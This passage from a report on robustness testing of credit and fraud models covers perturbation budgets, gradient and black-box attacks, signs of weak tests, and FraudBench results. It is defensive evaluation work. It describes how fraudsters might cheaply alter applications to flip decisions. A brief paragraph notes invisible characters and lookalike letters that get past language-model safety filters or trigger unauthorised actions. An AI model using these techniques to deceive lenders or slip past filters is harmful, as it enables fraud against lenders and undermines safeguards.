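There is little evidence to guide the choice of distance measure. *TabularBench* (2024), a set of standard robustness tests for models that use tabular data, uses ℓ2 but notes that nobody has compared the proposed measures with one another or with human judgement. For a lender, ℓ∞ with a separate budget for each field has a practical advantage, because staff can read every budget in the field's own units.

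Researchers more often standardise the fields by subtracting each field's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, then apply one ε to all of them. If incomes have a standard deviation of $50,000 and instalments one of $250, an ε of 0.1 allows changes of $5,000 and $25. These amounts depend on how much borrowers differ from one another, not on how far someone can misstate a figure. Standardising does not remove the effect of outliers either. If one applicant with an income of $8.7 million joins 1,000 others who average $75,000, the income change allowed for everyone rises from $5,000 to nearly $28,000.

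Zeng and colleagues use an ε of 0.1 and describe it as a stress test that does not model an attacker's costs. Simonetto and colleagues chose 0.2, on fields scaled from 0 to 1, because their attacks often succeeded at that level and gained little from larger values. Choosing ε this way is sensible for comparing defences, but it gives a lender no reason to think that real applications vary by that much.

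In *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021) argue that giving every field the same perturbation budget does not produce realistic examples in finance. They found that models trained with a different budget for each field were more robust to realistic attacks on malware, credit-risk and spam data.

### Three grounds for a budget

A lender can base a budget on measurement error by comparing the figures applicants stated for past loans with their documents. It might choose the gap that 95 per cent of those records stay within. Rounding accounts for part of this gap, since an applicant who rounds to the nearest $5,000 can be off by $2,500, or 0.025 on the small network's scale. A budget set this way suits the duty in Article 15 to withstand errors, but an applicant who lies deliberately may exceed it.

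The tolerance of the lender's document checks limits how far an applicant can lie. Suppose staff accept any stated income up to 10 per cent above the payslips. B, who earns $50,000, can then claim $55,000. This raises the score from −0.10 to −0.05, and the lender still refuses the loan. With a tolerance of 20 per cent, B could claim $60,000 and reach the cut-off. The lender sets this tolerance, so it can tighten the check instead of retraining the network. The tolerance does not limit changes to fields that nobody checks, and it does not work if the payslips are forged.

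Kireev and colleagues base the budget on the attacker's costs and gains. They object that distance has no clear meaning for financial records. It is unclear, for example, whether changing a payment from $200 to $201 is "imperceptible", or how far an Android phone is from an iPhone. They ask instead what each change would cost the attacker. For online card fraud they assume $0.10 to disguise the type of device, $0.20 for a new email domain and $20 for a different type of card, based on prices in illegal online markets. An attack is worthwhile if the gain minus the cost is at least the profit the attacker wants:

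```
budget for this case = gain − desired profit
```

A fraudster who only wants to break even can afford to change the device and the email domain for a $15 payment, but not the card. A $200 payment would cover the cost of changing all three.

For home loans, Kireev and colleagues count the amount borrowed as the gain. Their prices for the 25 alterations that don't involve income or outside credit scores total about $4,340. A fraudster seeking a $10,000 loan could pay for all of them, including a fake diploma, and have more than $5,600 left. A budget based on the gain would therefore rule out few changes to a loan application, so the lender would have to rely on fields that are much harder to fake. The prices are rough assumptions, but the lender needs only a lower bound on the costs, because a model that withstands an attacker with low costs also withstands one with higher costs.

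Article 15 treats errors and attacks separately, so a lender does best to keep a separate set of budgets for each. The budgets for errors can be based on measurement error. For attacks, the lender can use the document tolerance for fields that staff check and the attacker's costs for the rest. Budgets for attacks can also be one-sided. For example, a budget for debt can cover only understatement, because applicants have no reason to overstate what they owe.

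### Stating what must stay the same

Local robustness at an application x means that the decision is the same throughout its perturbation set S(x):

```
decision(x′) = decision(x)  for every x′ in S(x)

S(x) = all x′ that obey the domain constraints, where
       |x′i − xi| ≤ εi  for every mutable field i
       x′i = xi         for every fixed field i
```

The constraints determine the values of derived fields, such as the instalment. Suppose the budgets are $5,000 for income and six percentage points for utilisation, in either direction. The largest possible shift in the score is the sum of each slope times its budget, or 1 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.06 = 0.17. A's score can fall from 0.20 to no lower than 0.03, so the approval stands and the decision is locally robust under this specification. B's score can rise from −0.10 to 0.07, which turns the refusal into an approval, so B's decision is not locally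 robust.

A limit on how far the score moves is a different property. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, distinguish two such limits. Standard robustness allows the score to move by at most a fixed amount δ within the budget. Lipschitz robustness requires the movement to be in proportion to the input change:

```
|score(x′) − score(x)| ≤ L × (size of the change from x to x′)
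```

A Lipschitz bound implies standard robustness with δ = L × ε. The converse is false, because a score that never moves by more than δ could still jump by that amount after a tiny change in the input. Neither limit alone guarantees that the decision stays the same, since a shift of only 0.12 takes B from refusal to approval. A larger change, such as a fall from 0.9 to 0.5, can leave an approval in place.

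A tester can use a Lipschitz bound and the score's distance from the cut-off to calculate how large a change a decision is guaranteed to withstand. In the small network, L is 3 under the ℓ∞ norm, so every applicant has a safe radius of at least one third of that distance. For A, this gives 0.067, which is the exact safe radius. For an applicant with an income of $30,000, utilisation of 90 per cent and a score of −0.8, it guarantees 0.267, although the refusal withstands changes of up to 0.367. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on networks designed for such guarantees, uses the term "certificate" for a safe radius that a program can return for a given input.

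The choice of property can change the result. Casadio and colleagues trained a clothing-recognition network to satisfy a Lipschitz bound, then checked it with Marabou, a program that proves properties of networks. The network satisfied standard robustness on 100 per cent of the test images, kept the correct class on 34 per cent and met the Lipschitz bound on none. A bank that buys a "robust" model should ask which property the vendor tested.

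### The pass mark and the population

Local robustness concerns one application, so the lender must also decide what share of applications has to pass, and whether to calculate that share from all applications or only from those the model decided correctly. Suppose a model decides 80 per cent of cases correctly and an attack flips a tenth of those decisions. The model withstands the attack in 90 per cent of the cases it had decided correctly, but its robust accuracy over all cases is 72 per cent. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, point out that robust accuracy and the attack's success rate add up to one only if the attack starts from correctly decided cases.

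Lenders often cannot tell whether a refusal was correct, because a refused applicant has no loan to repay. For refusals, the specification can at least require the decision to stay the same. Casadio and colleagues also recommend comparing the model with its own original output, to separate prediction errors from robustness failures.

The population to test depends on the threat. *TabularBench* attacks only loans that the model has correctly classified as ones to reject, because an attacker gains by getting these approved. That suits a test against manipulation, but a test against error must also include approvals, because A can lose a loan through a typing error.

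A pass rate for a large population can also hide a high failure rate in a small group. If 50 of 1,000 decisions flip and all 50 are among the 100 applications nearest the cut-off, the pass rate is 95 per cent overall and 50 per cent near the cut-off. The lender should report both rates. It should also report results at several budgets, starting from zero, where robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy, because this makes it harder to select a single budget that flatters the model.

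### The cut-off objection

Global robustness extends the requirement from chosen applications to every possible input. Izza and Marques-Silva prove that no model that takes continuous inputs and produces more than one decision can satisfy it. The decision must change somewhere on the line between an approved applicant and a refused one, and cases next to that point are fragile under any budget above zero. Retraining can move the point but cannot remove it. Between A and B, the decision changes at an income of $53,333 and utilisation of 46.67 per cent, where the score is exactly 0. An applicant there gets the loan but would lose it with the slightest rise in utilisation.

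Rounding the inputs does not help much. If the lender records utilisation in whole percentage points, a budget below one point allows no change, so every decision passes trivially. With a budget of one point, some neighbouring records will still receive different decisions.

Izza and Marques-Silva conclude that certifying robustness is futile, and that tests on sampled cases mislead because they miss the fragile points. This is a sound criticism of the claim that a model is robust everywhere, but it does not refute a claim that 97 per cent of last year's applications would keep their decisions under stated budgets. Izza and Marques-Silva reply that future inputs may not follow the distribution inferred from past data. This matters in lending because applicants who learn where the cut-off lies may report figures just on the right side of it, which would raise the share of fragile cases after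 launch.

A lender can still make a claim about all inputs if it excludes those that score close to the cut-off. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) applies the requirement only to inputs on which the network is sufficiently confident. In the small network, a change of 0.05 in each field shifts the score by at most 0.15. Such a change therefore cannot move an applicant across the cut-off if their score is more than 0.15 away from it, whatever their income and utilisation.

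*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) adds a class for inputs that the network cannot certify. A lender could similarly refer uncertain applications to staff. It would refuse scores below −0.075, approve scores of 0.075 or more and refer those in between. No change of 0.05 in each field could then turn a refusal into an approval, although it could move B from refusal to referral. The lender would have to pay staff to decide the referred cases, and protecting against larger changes would require a wider referral band.

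The objection therefore rules out a pass mark of 100 per cent over all possible inputs. It still allows a pass rate in a named population, or a guarantee that excludes a band around the cut-off.

### The honest-change objection

Some small changes should alter the decision. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of an applicant whose status changes from employed to unemployed. Only one field changes, but the risk rises and a refusal may be right. Casadio and colleagues make a similar point about images that are hard to classify, and warn that training a network to ignore small changes to such images can reduce its accuracy.

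Researchers disagree about whether a robustness test should exclude such changes. Sarkar and colleagues assumed that a small enough change leaves the true loan grade the same. Kireev and colleagues deliberately impose no such condition, and treat any feasible change that gets attackers what they want within their budget as a threat. Their view is convincing for card fraud, because a payment with a stolen card is still fraud if the thief switches phones. It is less convincing for credit, where the change may be real and may make the applicant a better risk.

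Since an honest B and a dishonest B who both report 44 per cent get the same score, no specification can require the network to tell them apart. The lender can do so by making the budget depend on the evidence. Suppose it has verified the income and a bureau confirms the 44 per cent. If the lender allows one percentage point for bureau error, the score can fall only from 0.02 to 0, and the approval stands. If only B has reported the 44 per cent, the lender might allow six points. The true score could then be as low as −0.10, so the lender asks for a card statement before approving the loan. This delays honest applicants, and those who cannot produce the document may lose the loan.

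Evidence does not help when an applicant pays down the card for a day, because the figure the bureau confirms is true. The lender then needs a different input, such as average utilisation over several months. Local robustness also does not ensure that a real fall in debt counts in the applicant's favour. That requires a separate property, monotonicity.

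## Searching for an input change that flips the decision

A lender cannot try every altered application that its specification permits. If an attack can change 28 fields, and each can only fall by a fixed amount, stay the same or rise by a fixed amount, one application has about 23 trillion versions. An attack test uses the model's responses to decide which versions to try. If it finds a permitted change that flips the decision, the model fails the specification for that application. If it finds none, either no such change exists or the search missed it, so testers spend much of their time checking that the search was good enough.

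### Following the gradient

The simplest attack makes the worst-case change for a weighted sum, using the signs of the network's gradient in place of those of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues called it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). To turn a refusal into an approval, the tester computes:

```
x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of the score at x)
```

For applicant B the gradient is (1, −2), so the signs are +1 for income and −1 for utilisation. With ε = 0.04, the application moves from (0.50, 0.50) to (0.54, 0.46). The score rises from −0.10 to 0.02 and the lender approves. With ε = 0.03, the score reaches only −0.01 and the lender still refuses. To turn an approval into a refusal, the tester subtracts the step instead of adding it.

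FGSM needs only one gradient calculation. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that it was designed to be fast, not to find the smallest change. It can also miss a flip altogether, as it does for a third applicant, C, who has an income of $10,000 and utilisation of 30 per cent. Both ReLU units output zero, so the score is −0.10 and small changes to either field don't affect it. The gradient is therefore (0, 0), and FGSM leaves the input unchanged. But changing each field by 0.07, to (0.17, 0.23), switches on h1 and raises the score to 0.01. C's refusal is therefore not robust at ε = 0.07, although FGSM fails to find the change that flips it.

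Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the main tool for testing and training robust networks. With a step size α, the rule is:

```
x(t+1) = P( x(t) + α × sign(gradient of the score at x(t)) )
```

The projection P returns any field outside its budget to the nearest permitted value. With α = 0.01 and ε = 0.04, B's score rises from −0.10 to −0.07, −0.04, −0.01 and 0.02 over four steps. A fifth step would reach (0.55, 0.45), and P would bring it back to (0.54, 0.46). PGD does no better than FGSM here because the slope is constant along the path. In a larger network, units switch on and off along the path, and PGD accounts for this by recomputing the gradient at each step.

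A random start helps with C, where small steps alone fail because every step has length zero. A random point within 0.07 of C's application has a 15 per cent chance of activating h1, and if it does, PGD reaches a change that flips the decision. With twenty random starts, PGD finds such a change more than 95 per cent of the time.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar values of the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. They conjectured that a network that resists PGD will resist any gradient-based attack, though they could not rule out isolated points with higher loss. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack. This evidence all comes from images and applies poorly to loan records, which must obey domain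 constraints.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, start from the opposite end and look for the smallest change that flips the decision. Their algorithm treats the score as a straight slope, calculates the shortest route to the cut-off, moves there, and repeats the calculation until the decision changes:

```
change = −score × gradient / (sum of the squared slopes)
```

For B this gives 0.10 × (1, −2) / 5 = (0.02, −0.04). The new application, with an income of $52,000 and utilisation of 46 per cent, scores 0, which the lender approves. DeepFool usually makes the change 2 per cent larger to ensure that it crosses the decision boundary. The version for the ℓ∞ norm divides by the sum of the absolute slopes instead, and moves each of B's fields by B's safe radius, 0.033. In a larger network DeepFool gives only an upper limit on the safe radius, because it always follows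 the route that looks shortest and may miss a shorter one. It fails for C because it would have to divide by zero.

In tests on image networks by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, DeepFool needed changes about five times smaller than FGSM did on a handwritten-digit network, and more than ten times smaller on two large photograph classifiers. Measuring those networks with FGSM alone would have made them seem far more robust than they were.

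### Keeping the altered record valid

A gradient attack on a loan record needs several additions. The simplest is to set the gradient to zero for every field that the mask holds fixed. If a bureau supplies B's utilisation, the attack can raise only income. With ε = 0.04 it reaches (0.54, 0.50), where the score is −0.06, so the decision no longer flips.

Domain constraints are harder to handle. The 2021 constrained version of PGD by Simonetto and colleagues, C-PGD, turns each rule into a penalty that is zero when the record obeys the rule and grows as the record departs from it:

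| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| a equals b | the absolute difference between a and b |
| a is at most b | a − b if positive, otherwise 0 |
| both rules hold | the sum of their penalties |
| at least one rule holds | the smaller penalty |

A record with nine open accounts but only seven in total has a penalty of 2. The attack maximises the loss minus the sum of the penalties. The tester has to scale the fields first, because otherwise the penalty for an instalment that is wrong by a few dollars could outweigh the model's loss.

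On a LendingClub network, ordinary PGD flipped 22.2 per cent of the cases, but none of the altered records obeyed all the rules. Simonetto and colleagues then used a mathematical solver to search for a valid record near each altered one. The solver either found none within the budget or found one that no longer flipped the decision. C-PGD, which accounts for the rules at every step, produced valid flips in 9.85 per cent of cases.

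That is still a weak attack, as its inventors later showed. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, rebuilt it as CAPGD, short for constrained adaptive PGD, with four changes:

- After each step, a repair operation recalculates every derived field, such as the instalment, from the other fields.
- The step size starts at 2ε and adapts. At set checkpoints the attack halves it if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving.
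- Each move combines 75 per cent of the new step with 25 per cent of the previous move, which carries the search across small dips.
- The attack runs once from the original record and once from a random point within the budget.

CAPGD flipped every case that C-PGD or an older gradient attack could flip, plus 6,597 that neither could. Part of this advantage comes from C-PGD's settings. C-PGD ran for ten iterations, with a first step of a tenth of ε and each later step a tenth of the one before. Together, these steps could cover only about 11 per cent of the perturbation budget ε. C-PGD did not change the accuracy of any of the five LendingClub networks.

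Removing one component of the attack at a time gives clearer evidence. Without the repair operation, the measured robust accuracy of one LendingClub network rose from 6.3 to 30.4 per cent, although the network was unchanged. The repair made almost no difference on the phishing and hospital data, where the rules are simpler. Testers of credit models therefore have particular reason to check that the attack includes the repair.

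Rules that cannot be written as a simple formula for one field need a different kind of repair. Dogoulis, Bernier and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories*, alternate PGD steps with a learned correction. A denoising model trained on valid records moves the altered record back towards valid ones, guided by a penalty gradient. The correction can settle on a poor solution if it starts too far from valid data, so the tester still has to check every result against the rules.

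### Evolving a population of altered records

MOEVA, which Simonetto and colleagues introduced alongside C-PGD, replaces the gradient with a genetic algorithm. It works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the original application. They all obey the rules, and in trials this worked better than starting from random records.
2. Create new records by combining the fields of two existing ones and randomly altering some mutable features.
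3. Rate each record on three aims: a low predicted probability of the unwanted class, a small distance from the original, and a low total penalty for broken rules.
4. Keep the records that no other record beats on all three aims, and repeat from step 2.

The attack succeeds when a record crosses the cut-off, stays within the budget and has a penalty of zero. The search keeps these aims separate, so it can retain both a record that nearly flips the decision but breaks a rule and a valid record that is further from the cut-off. Combining the two later may produce a valid record that flips the decision. MOEVA found valid flips for 97.48 per cent of the cases on the LendingClub network, compared with 9.85 per cent for C-PGD.

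With 100 generations of 100 new records, MOEVA evaluates the model about 10,000 times for each application. To save time, the constrained adaptive attack (CAA) runs CAPGD first and uses MOEVA only on the applications that CAPGD fails to flip. On one LendingClub network, this cut the running time from 50 seconds to 10. Across all the data, Simonetto and colleagues also found 477 records that only CAPGD could flip and 953 that only MOEVA could. They recommend CAA as the minimum test for any new defence on tabular data.

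On one of the 20 combinations of network and dataset, a slower search called BF* found a few more flips than even CAA, giving a robust accuracy of 53.0 per cent instead of 53.6. A tester should therefore count an application as flipped if any attack flips it. The worst-case scenario in AURORA, the open-source audit tool of Silva and colleagues, is less strict because it reports only the single most effective attack. If one attack flips ten applications and another flips ten different ones, it counts ten failures instead of twenty.

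### When the tester sees only scores or decisions

Many financial models offer no useful gradient. A decision tree compares an input with a threshold, so its score stays flat and then jumps. If a tree adds 0.2 to the score for incomes above $55,000, the slope is zero at both $54,000 and $56,000. Every applicant is then in C's position. A bank that buys a model from a vendor can often submit applications and read the result but cannot see the weights. Attacks for these situations are called black-box attacks. Some use the score, and others use only the decision.

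MOEVA needs only scores, so it also works on random forests, which average many trees. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) proposes a simpler method for images. It changes a randomly placed square of pixels as much as the budget allows and keeps the change only if the score moves toward a different decision. The squares shrink as the search goes on. The method needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than a recent competing attack on large photograph classifiers, and it sometimes beat attacks that used gradients.

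Squares suit images because neighbouring pixels are related. The order of columns in a loan file is arbitrary, so a tester has to replace the squares with random groups of fields and add the mask and the repair. Moving fields straight to their limits still helps. Applicant C has four possible combinations of a rise or fall of 0.07 in both fields, and one of them flips the decision. A tester can find it in at most four queries, whereas a gradient attack starting from C's own application would run forever.

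*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) describes an attack that needs only the model's decisions. It starts from any input that already gets the wanted decision and moves it closer to the original. For B, a tester can start from A's approved application. The lender approves the midpoint between A and B, (0.55, 0.45), but refuses the point halfway from there to B, (0.525, 0.475). Each further query halves the gap between the closest approved and refused points, so the search closes in on the cut-off at (0.533, 0.467).

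At the cut-off, the attack submits many applications, each altered slightly in a random direction. It adds up the directions that lead to approval, subtracts those that lead to refusal, and takes the average. Near B this average points roughly along (1, −2), so the attack has estimated the direction of the gradient without seeing a score. It takes a step in that direction, halving the step if the new application is refused, and then searches back towards B for the cut-off. Over several rounds the result approaches (0.52, 0.46), the point DeepFool calculates. One run gives the smallest change the attack could find, which the tester can compare with any budget.

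Chen and colleagues stress the number of queries because online services limit them and may treat a stream of similar requests as fraud. Someone testing their own bank's model faces no such limits. The number of queries is still worth recording because it indicates how practical an attack would be, but limiting the test to few queries would weaken any claim that the model is robust.

Halving the gap does not work for categories, since nothing lies halfway between a car loan and a home-improvement loan. In *Boundary on the Table*, Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025) adapt the decision-only approach to tabular data. They rank the fields by SHAP values, which measure how much each input contributed to a prediction, and change the most influential fields first, replacing a category only with another valid one. Once the decision flips, they move the fields back towards their original values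 one at a time, as long as the decision stays flipped.

Kazoom and colleagues report success rates consistently above 90 per cent, on models ranging from classical classifiers to systems built on large language models. The attack widens its search until the decision changes, so a high success rate means little unless the size of the change is also reported. Calculating SHAP values also takes queries, which should be included in the query count.

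Another option is to attack a stand-in model and try the resulting records on the real one, as an outsider with no access to the real model would have to do. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) shows that a stand-in has become easier to obtain. A tabular foundation model such as TabPFN is trained in advance on artificial tables and then makes predictions from a set of example records, without further training. Records that caused errors in such models often caused errors in random forests and boosted trees too, and to a lesser extent in other neural networks. If the records don't flip the real model's decision, the tester learns little about it, because the two models may have different weak points.

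| Attack | Needs | Way of searching |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | gradient | one step to the limit |
| PGD | gradient | many small steps from several starts |
| DeepFool | gradient | repeated jumps to the estimated cut-off |
| CAPGD | gradient | PGD with penalties, repair and adaptive steps |
| MOEVA | scores | evolution of a population of records |
| CAA | gradient and scores | CAPGD, then MOEVA on the survivors |
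| Square | scores | random changes to the limit |
| HopSkipJump | decisions | halving the gap along the cut-off |

### Transactions, prices and words

Some financial models take a customer's transaction history as input instead of a fixed set of fields. A customer cannot edit past card payments but can make new ones, so the natural way to perturb the input is to add transactions. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records*, Fursov and colleagues (2021) studied attackers who add transactions to the end of a customer's sequence without knowing the bank's model. Each added transaction has a categorical merchant code and a numerical amount. They found that a couple of generated transactions were enough to fool a deep network.

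The budget for such a test is the number of added transactions and their total value. The search is large even for two added transactions. With 300 merchant codes and 20 amount bands, there are 6,000 possible transactions and 36 million ordered pairs, so testers use a stand-in model or a guided search to choose among them. The specification must also define which additions are plausible for the customer.

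Trading models differ in that their input is a stream of market data that many people produce. In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) limited the size of each attack by what it would cost the attacker, as a cost-based budget does for card fraud. The attacker alters the model's input by placing orders, and has to pay for any that find a buyer or seller.

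Timing is a further obstacle. PGD needs the whole input before it can calculate a change, and by then the trading model has already acted. In *Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020), Nehemya and colleagues therefore computed one fixed pattern in advance that would work at many moments:

```
find one δ, within the budget, that maximises the average of
loss(x1 + δ), loss(x2 + δ), …, loss(xn + δ)
```

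Here x1 to xn are stretches of past market data. In tests on a real market data stream, the pattern fooled three trading algorithms on later data that was not used to calculate it. It also worked when the attacker did not know the target model. The experiment assumes that the attacker can alter the data stream itself, a much stronger power than placing orders. For a trading firm, this result is chiefly a reason to secure its data feed.

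Some models predict share prices from social media posts. Words cannot be changed by a small numerical amount, so the search replaces them with others of similar meaning and keeps the swaps that move the prediction most. *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars* (Xie et al., 2022) reports that adding a slightly reworded copy of an existing tweet to the input of three stock-prediction models changed predictions and caused substantial losses in a trading simulation. A tester has to read a sample of the altered posts because a supposed synonym can change a post's meaning, in which case the new prediction may be right.

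Language models widen the set of inputs further. In their survey of attacks on financial AI, Zeng and colleagues list manipulations that a reader cannot see, such as zero-width characters and identical-looking letters from other alphabets, which can get past a safety filter or trigger an unauthorised action. The altered text may work as an instruction, whereas a false income figure only shifts a score. Zeng and colleagues add that research on attacks against language-model agents is moving faster than peer review, and that researchers still test many defences on simplified benchmarks. For a language model that assesses loan files, a basic robustness test would reorder the fields, reword the text and remove invisible characters while keeping the facts the same, then count how many decisions change.

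Tabular foundation models use the same transformer design as language models but take numbers and categories as input. When Djilani and colleagues ran CAA against two of them on LendingClub data, only about one decision in ten withstood the attack. Their attacker had full access to the model and to the example records it uses, so this result is a worst case.

### Signs of a weak test

High robust accuracy can come from a robust model or a weak attack. An auditor can often tell which from the results, without repeating the test, by checking for the following signs.

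**An attack's measured success can fall as the budget grows.** Every change allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one, so true robust accuracy can never rise with the budget ε. But when Simonetto and colleagues raised the budget from 1 to 5, measured robust accuracy for one LendingClub network rose from 38.5 to 48.9 per cent. The attack must have missed flips at the larger budget that it had found at the smaller one. True robust accuracy at a budget of 5 is therefore no more than about 38.5 per cent. A tester can correct the result by carrying every success forward to the larger budgets.

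At very large budgets almost every decision should flip, unless fixed fields prevent it. Suppose an applicant has used their whole card limit and the attack can change only income. The small network refuses this applicant at every income up to $100,000, where the score is still −0.6. The fixed card balance explains why this decision doesn't flip, and the tester should be able to name the responsible field in any such case. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that FGSM left some images correctly classified even at a very large ε, which was a failure of the attack.

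**More steps change nothing.** Mądry and colleagues observed that the loss normally levels off after a few steps of PGD, so a plateau is not a concern if the attack has made progress and different random starts end at similar values. It is a warning if the score has hardly moved from its starting value, as with applicant C.

A plateau can be very misleading. In tests on network traffic from a university, which included attacks by hijacked computers, more iterations of CAPGD made no difference. With MOEVA at its usual 100 generations, one network appeared to have a robust accuracy of 94 per cent. When Simonetto and colleagues doubled the generations, the figure fell below 40 per cent, and with 1,000 generations it was zero. Two other networks remained robust even then. A tester who had stopped at 100 generations could not have told these networks apart, so a report should show the result at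 several search lengths and for each type of attack.

**A black-box attack finds more flips than a gradient attack.** An attacker who knows the gradient can also run any attack that needs only scores, so if the gradient attack finds fewer flips, something is wrong with it. On the same network traffic data, the gradient attack CAPGD flipped no decisions of a neural network with 96.1 per cent accuracy, while the black-box attack MOEVA flipped every one. CAPGD may have failed because the gradient is flat or because it points towards records that the 360 rules for this data forbid. Some defences flatten the gradient without removing the flips, which is called gradient masking. Andriushchenko and colleagues name it as a frequent reason why models that seemed robust turned out not to be.

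**The attack produces invalid records.** Simonetto and colleagues count an invalid altered record as a correct decision. This is reasonable because the lender's checks would reject the record, but it means that an attack that ignores the validity rules makes any model look robust. On the LendingClub network, ordinary PGD flipped the decision in 22.2 per cent of cases, but its success rate would have been zero under this method. The tester should report flips before and after the validity check. A large gap means that the attack needs a better way to repair invalid records.

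A tester can also run the attack on a model for which the answer is known. On the small network, a working ℓ∞ attack should flip B at a budget of 0.034 but not at 0.033, and C at 0.07 but not at 0.06. An attack that fails to flip C at 0.07 needs more random starts or a black-box method alongside it before anyone relies on its results for a real credit model.

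## What attack tests have found in credit and fraud models, and how far retraining helps

Researchers have flipped many model decisions in attack tests on public loan and payment data, but the number depends heavily on the test procedure. In one comparison using the same network and loans, one procedure produced fewer than four valid flips and another produced more than 2,800. Retraining a model on altered records often makes it harder to fool, but some published gains are larger than a real defence could produce and come partly from how researchers built their test data.

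### Two scores for a ranking

Several of these studies measure how well a model ranks cases from risky to safe, because a ranking does not depend on where the lender sets its cut-off. The usual score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. AUC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing.

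When fraud is rare, AUC can look good even if most alarms are false, so fraud researchers often prefer PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. To calculate it, the tester ranks payments from riskiest to safest and, at each fraud, notes what share of the payments so far are frauds. PR-AUC is roughly the average of those shares. If a model ranks the two frauds among ten payments first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, so PR-AUC is 0.75. AUC is 14/16, or 0.875, because the first fraud outranks all eight honest payments and the second outranks six. Random guessing gives a PR-AUC equal to the share of frauds, so PR-AUC scores from datasets with different fraud rates are not comparable.

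### From 3.7 valid flips to 2,832

Zeng and colleagues built FraudBench to find out how much the handling of invalid records changes a robustness result. They used four public datasets:

| Dataset | Records | Bad cases | Rules a valid record obeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD | 284,807 card payments | 0.17% | none, because the fields are anonymised |
| IEEE-CIS | 590,540 online payments | 3.5% | valid categories, no negative amounts or counts |
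| LendingClub | 1,340,968 loans | 20% | instalment formula, valid loan term, open accounts no more than total accounts |
| Sparkov | 1,296,675 simulated card payments | 0.6% | valid categories, values within range |

They trained three models on a tenth of each dataset: a neural network with two hidden ReLU layers, XGBoost (a widely used model made of many decision trees), and an ensemble that averages those two with a logistic regression. They repeated everything with three random seeds and averaged the counts, so some counts are fractions.

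The main attack was CAPGD, with ten steps and a budget of 0.1 standard deviations for each numerical field. Zeng and colleagues first ran it on the network with no rules enforced, and discarded the invalid records afterwards. Next they repaired each record after every step of the attack. Finally they kept the repair and also froze the fields that an attacker cannot change. The number of flips that obeyed all the rules was:

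| Procedure | LendingClub | IEEE-CIS | Sparkov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard invalid records after the attack | 3.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Repair records during the attack | 2,071.0 | 93.7 | 17.0 |
| Repair records and freeze fixed fields | 2,832.3 | 4.3 | 13.0 |

The first LendingClub figure is tiny because an attack that ignores the rules almost never produces a record that satisfies the instalment formula. With repair, each step starts from a record that does. The network is the same in all three rows, so a bank that used only the first procedure would conclude that its model was safe when the attack was just poorly designed.

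Freezing fields raised the LendingClub count because it made the flips valid, while their total number barely changed. With repair alone, 73.2 per cent of flips were valid, which implies about 2,829 flips in total, compared with 2,832 after freezing. The rules that still failed after repair probably involved bureau fields, such as the number of open accounts, which the attack could not change once they were frozen. The fields that a borrower controls were enough to flip as many decisions as all the fields together. The test set held about 26,800 loans, so the attack flipped at least one in ten.

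IEEE-CIS gave the opposite result because its network relies mostly on fields that a card thief cannot alter. Once Zeng and colleagues froze those fields, valid flips fell from 93.7 to 4.3, and the network's PR-AUC under attack was 0.412, close to its clean score of 0.433. This is encouraging for payment firms, but the result depends on the list of frozen fields, which they call conservative. The test also leaves out a thief who switches to another type of card, because at this budget the repair undoes every change of category.

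The LendingClub count has two further weaknesses for a lender. First, it includes flips in both directions, because the attack pushes every record towards the wrong answer, making good borrowers look risky and bad ones look safe. PR-AUC fell from 0.308 to 0.105, about as low as it can go when a fifth of loans default. The attack had almost exactly reversed the ranking, which no real group of applicants would do. Second, the budget is a stress-test setting, not an estimate of how far applicants misstate their figures. In the LendingClub data that Niewzwaag and colleagues used, a tenth of a standard deviation is about $6,200 of income or $840 of loan amount.

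The CCFD results support no conclusion. PR-AUC fell from 0.683 to 0.598 under attack, but that drop is smaller than the standard deviation between seeds, which was 0.189 even before the attack. The test set contains only about ten frauds, at a fraud rate of 0.17 per cent.

### Which model looks most robust

Zeng and colleagues also compared the three model families with Square Attack, which needs only scores and therefore works on decision trees. The ranking changed when they discarded invalid records. These are the PR-AUC scores under attack:

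| Dataset | Model | All altered records | Invalid records discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | Network | 0.109 | 0.432 |
| IEEE-CIS | XGBoost | 0.037 | 0.548 |
| IEEE-CIS | Ensemble | 0.063 | 0.516 |
| LendingClub | Network | 0.121 | 0.305 |
| LendingClub | XGBoost | 0.179 | 0.360 |
| LendingClub | Ensemble | 0.139 | 0.367 |

On IEEE-CIS the order reversed completely between the two columns, so a bank choosing the most robust model would pick the network from one and XGBoost from the other. On LendingClub the ensemble overtook XGBoost by only 0.007. XGBoost came first in both columns on the other two datasets.

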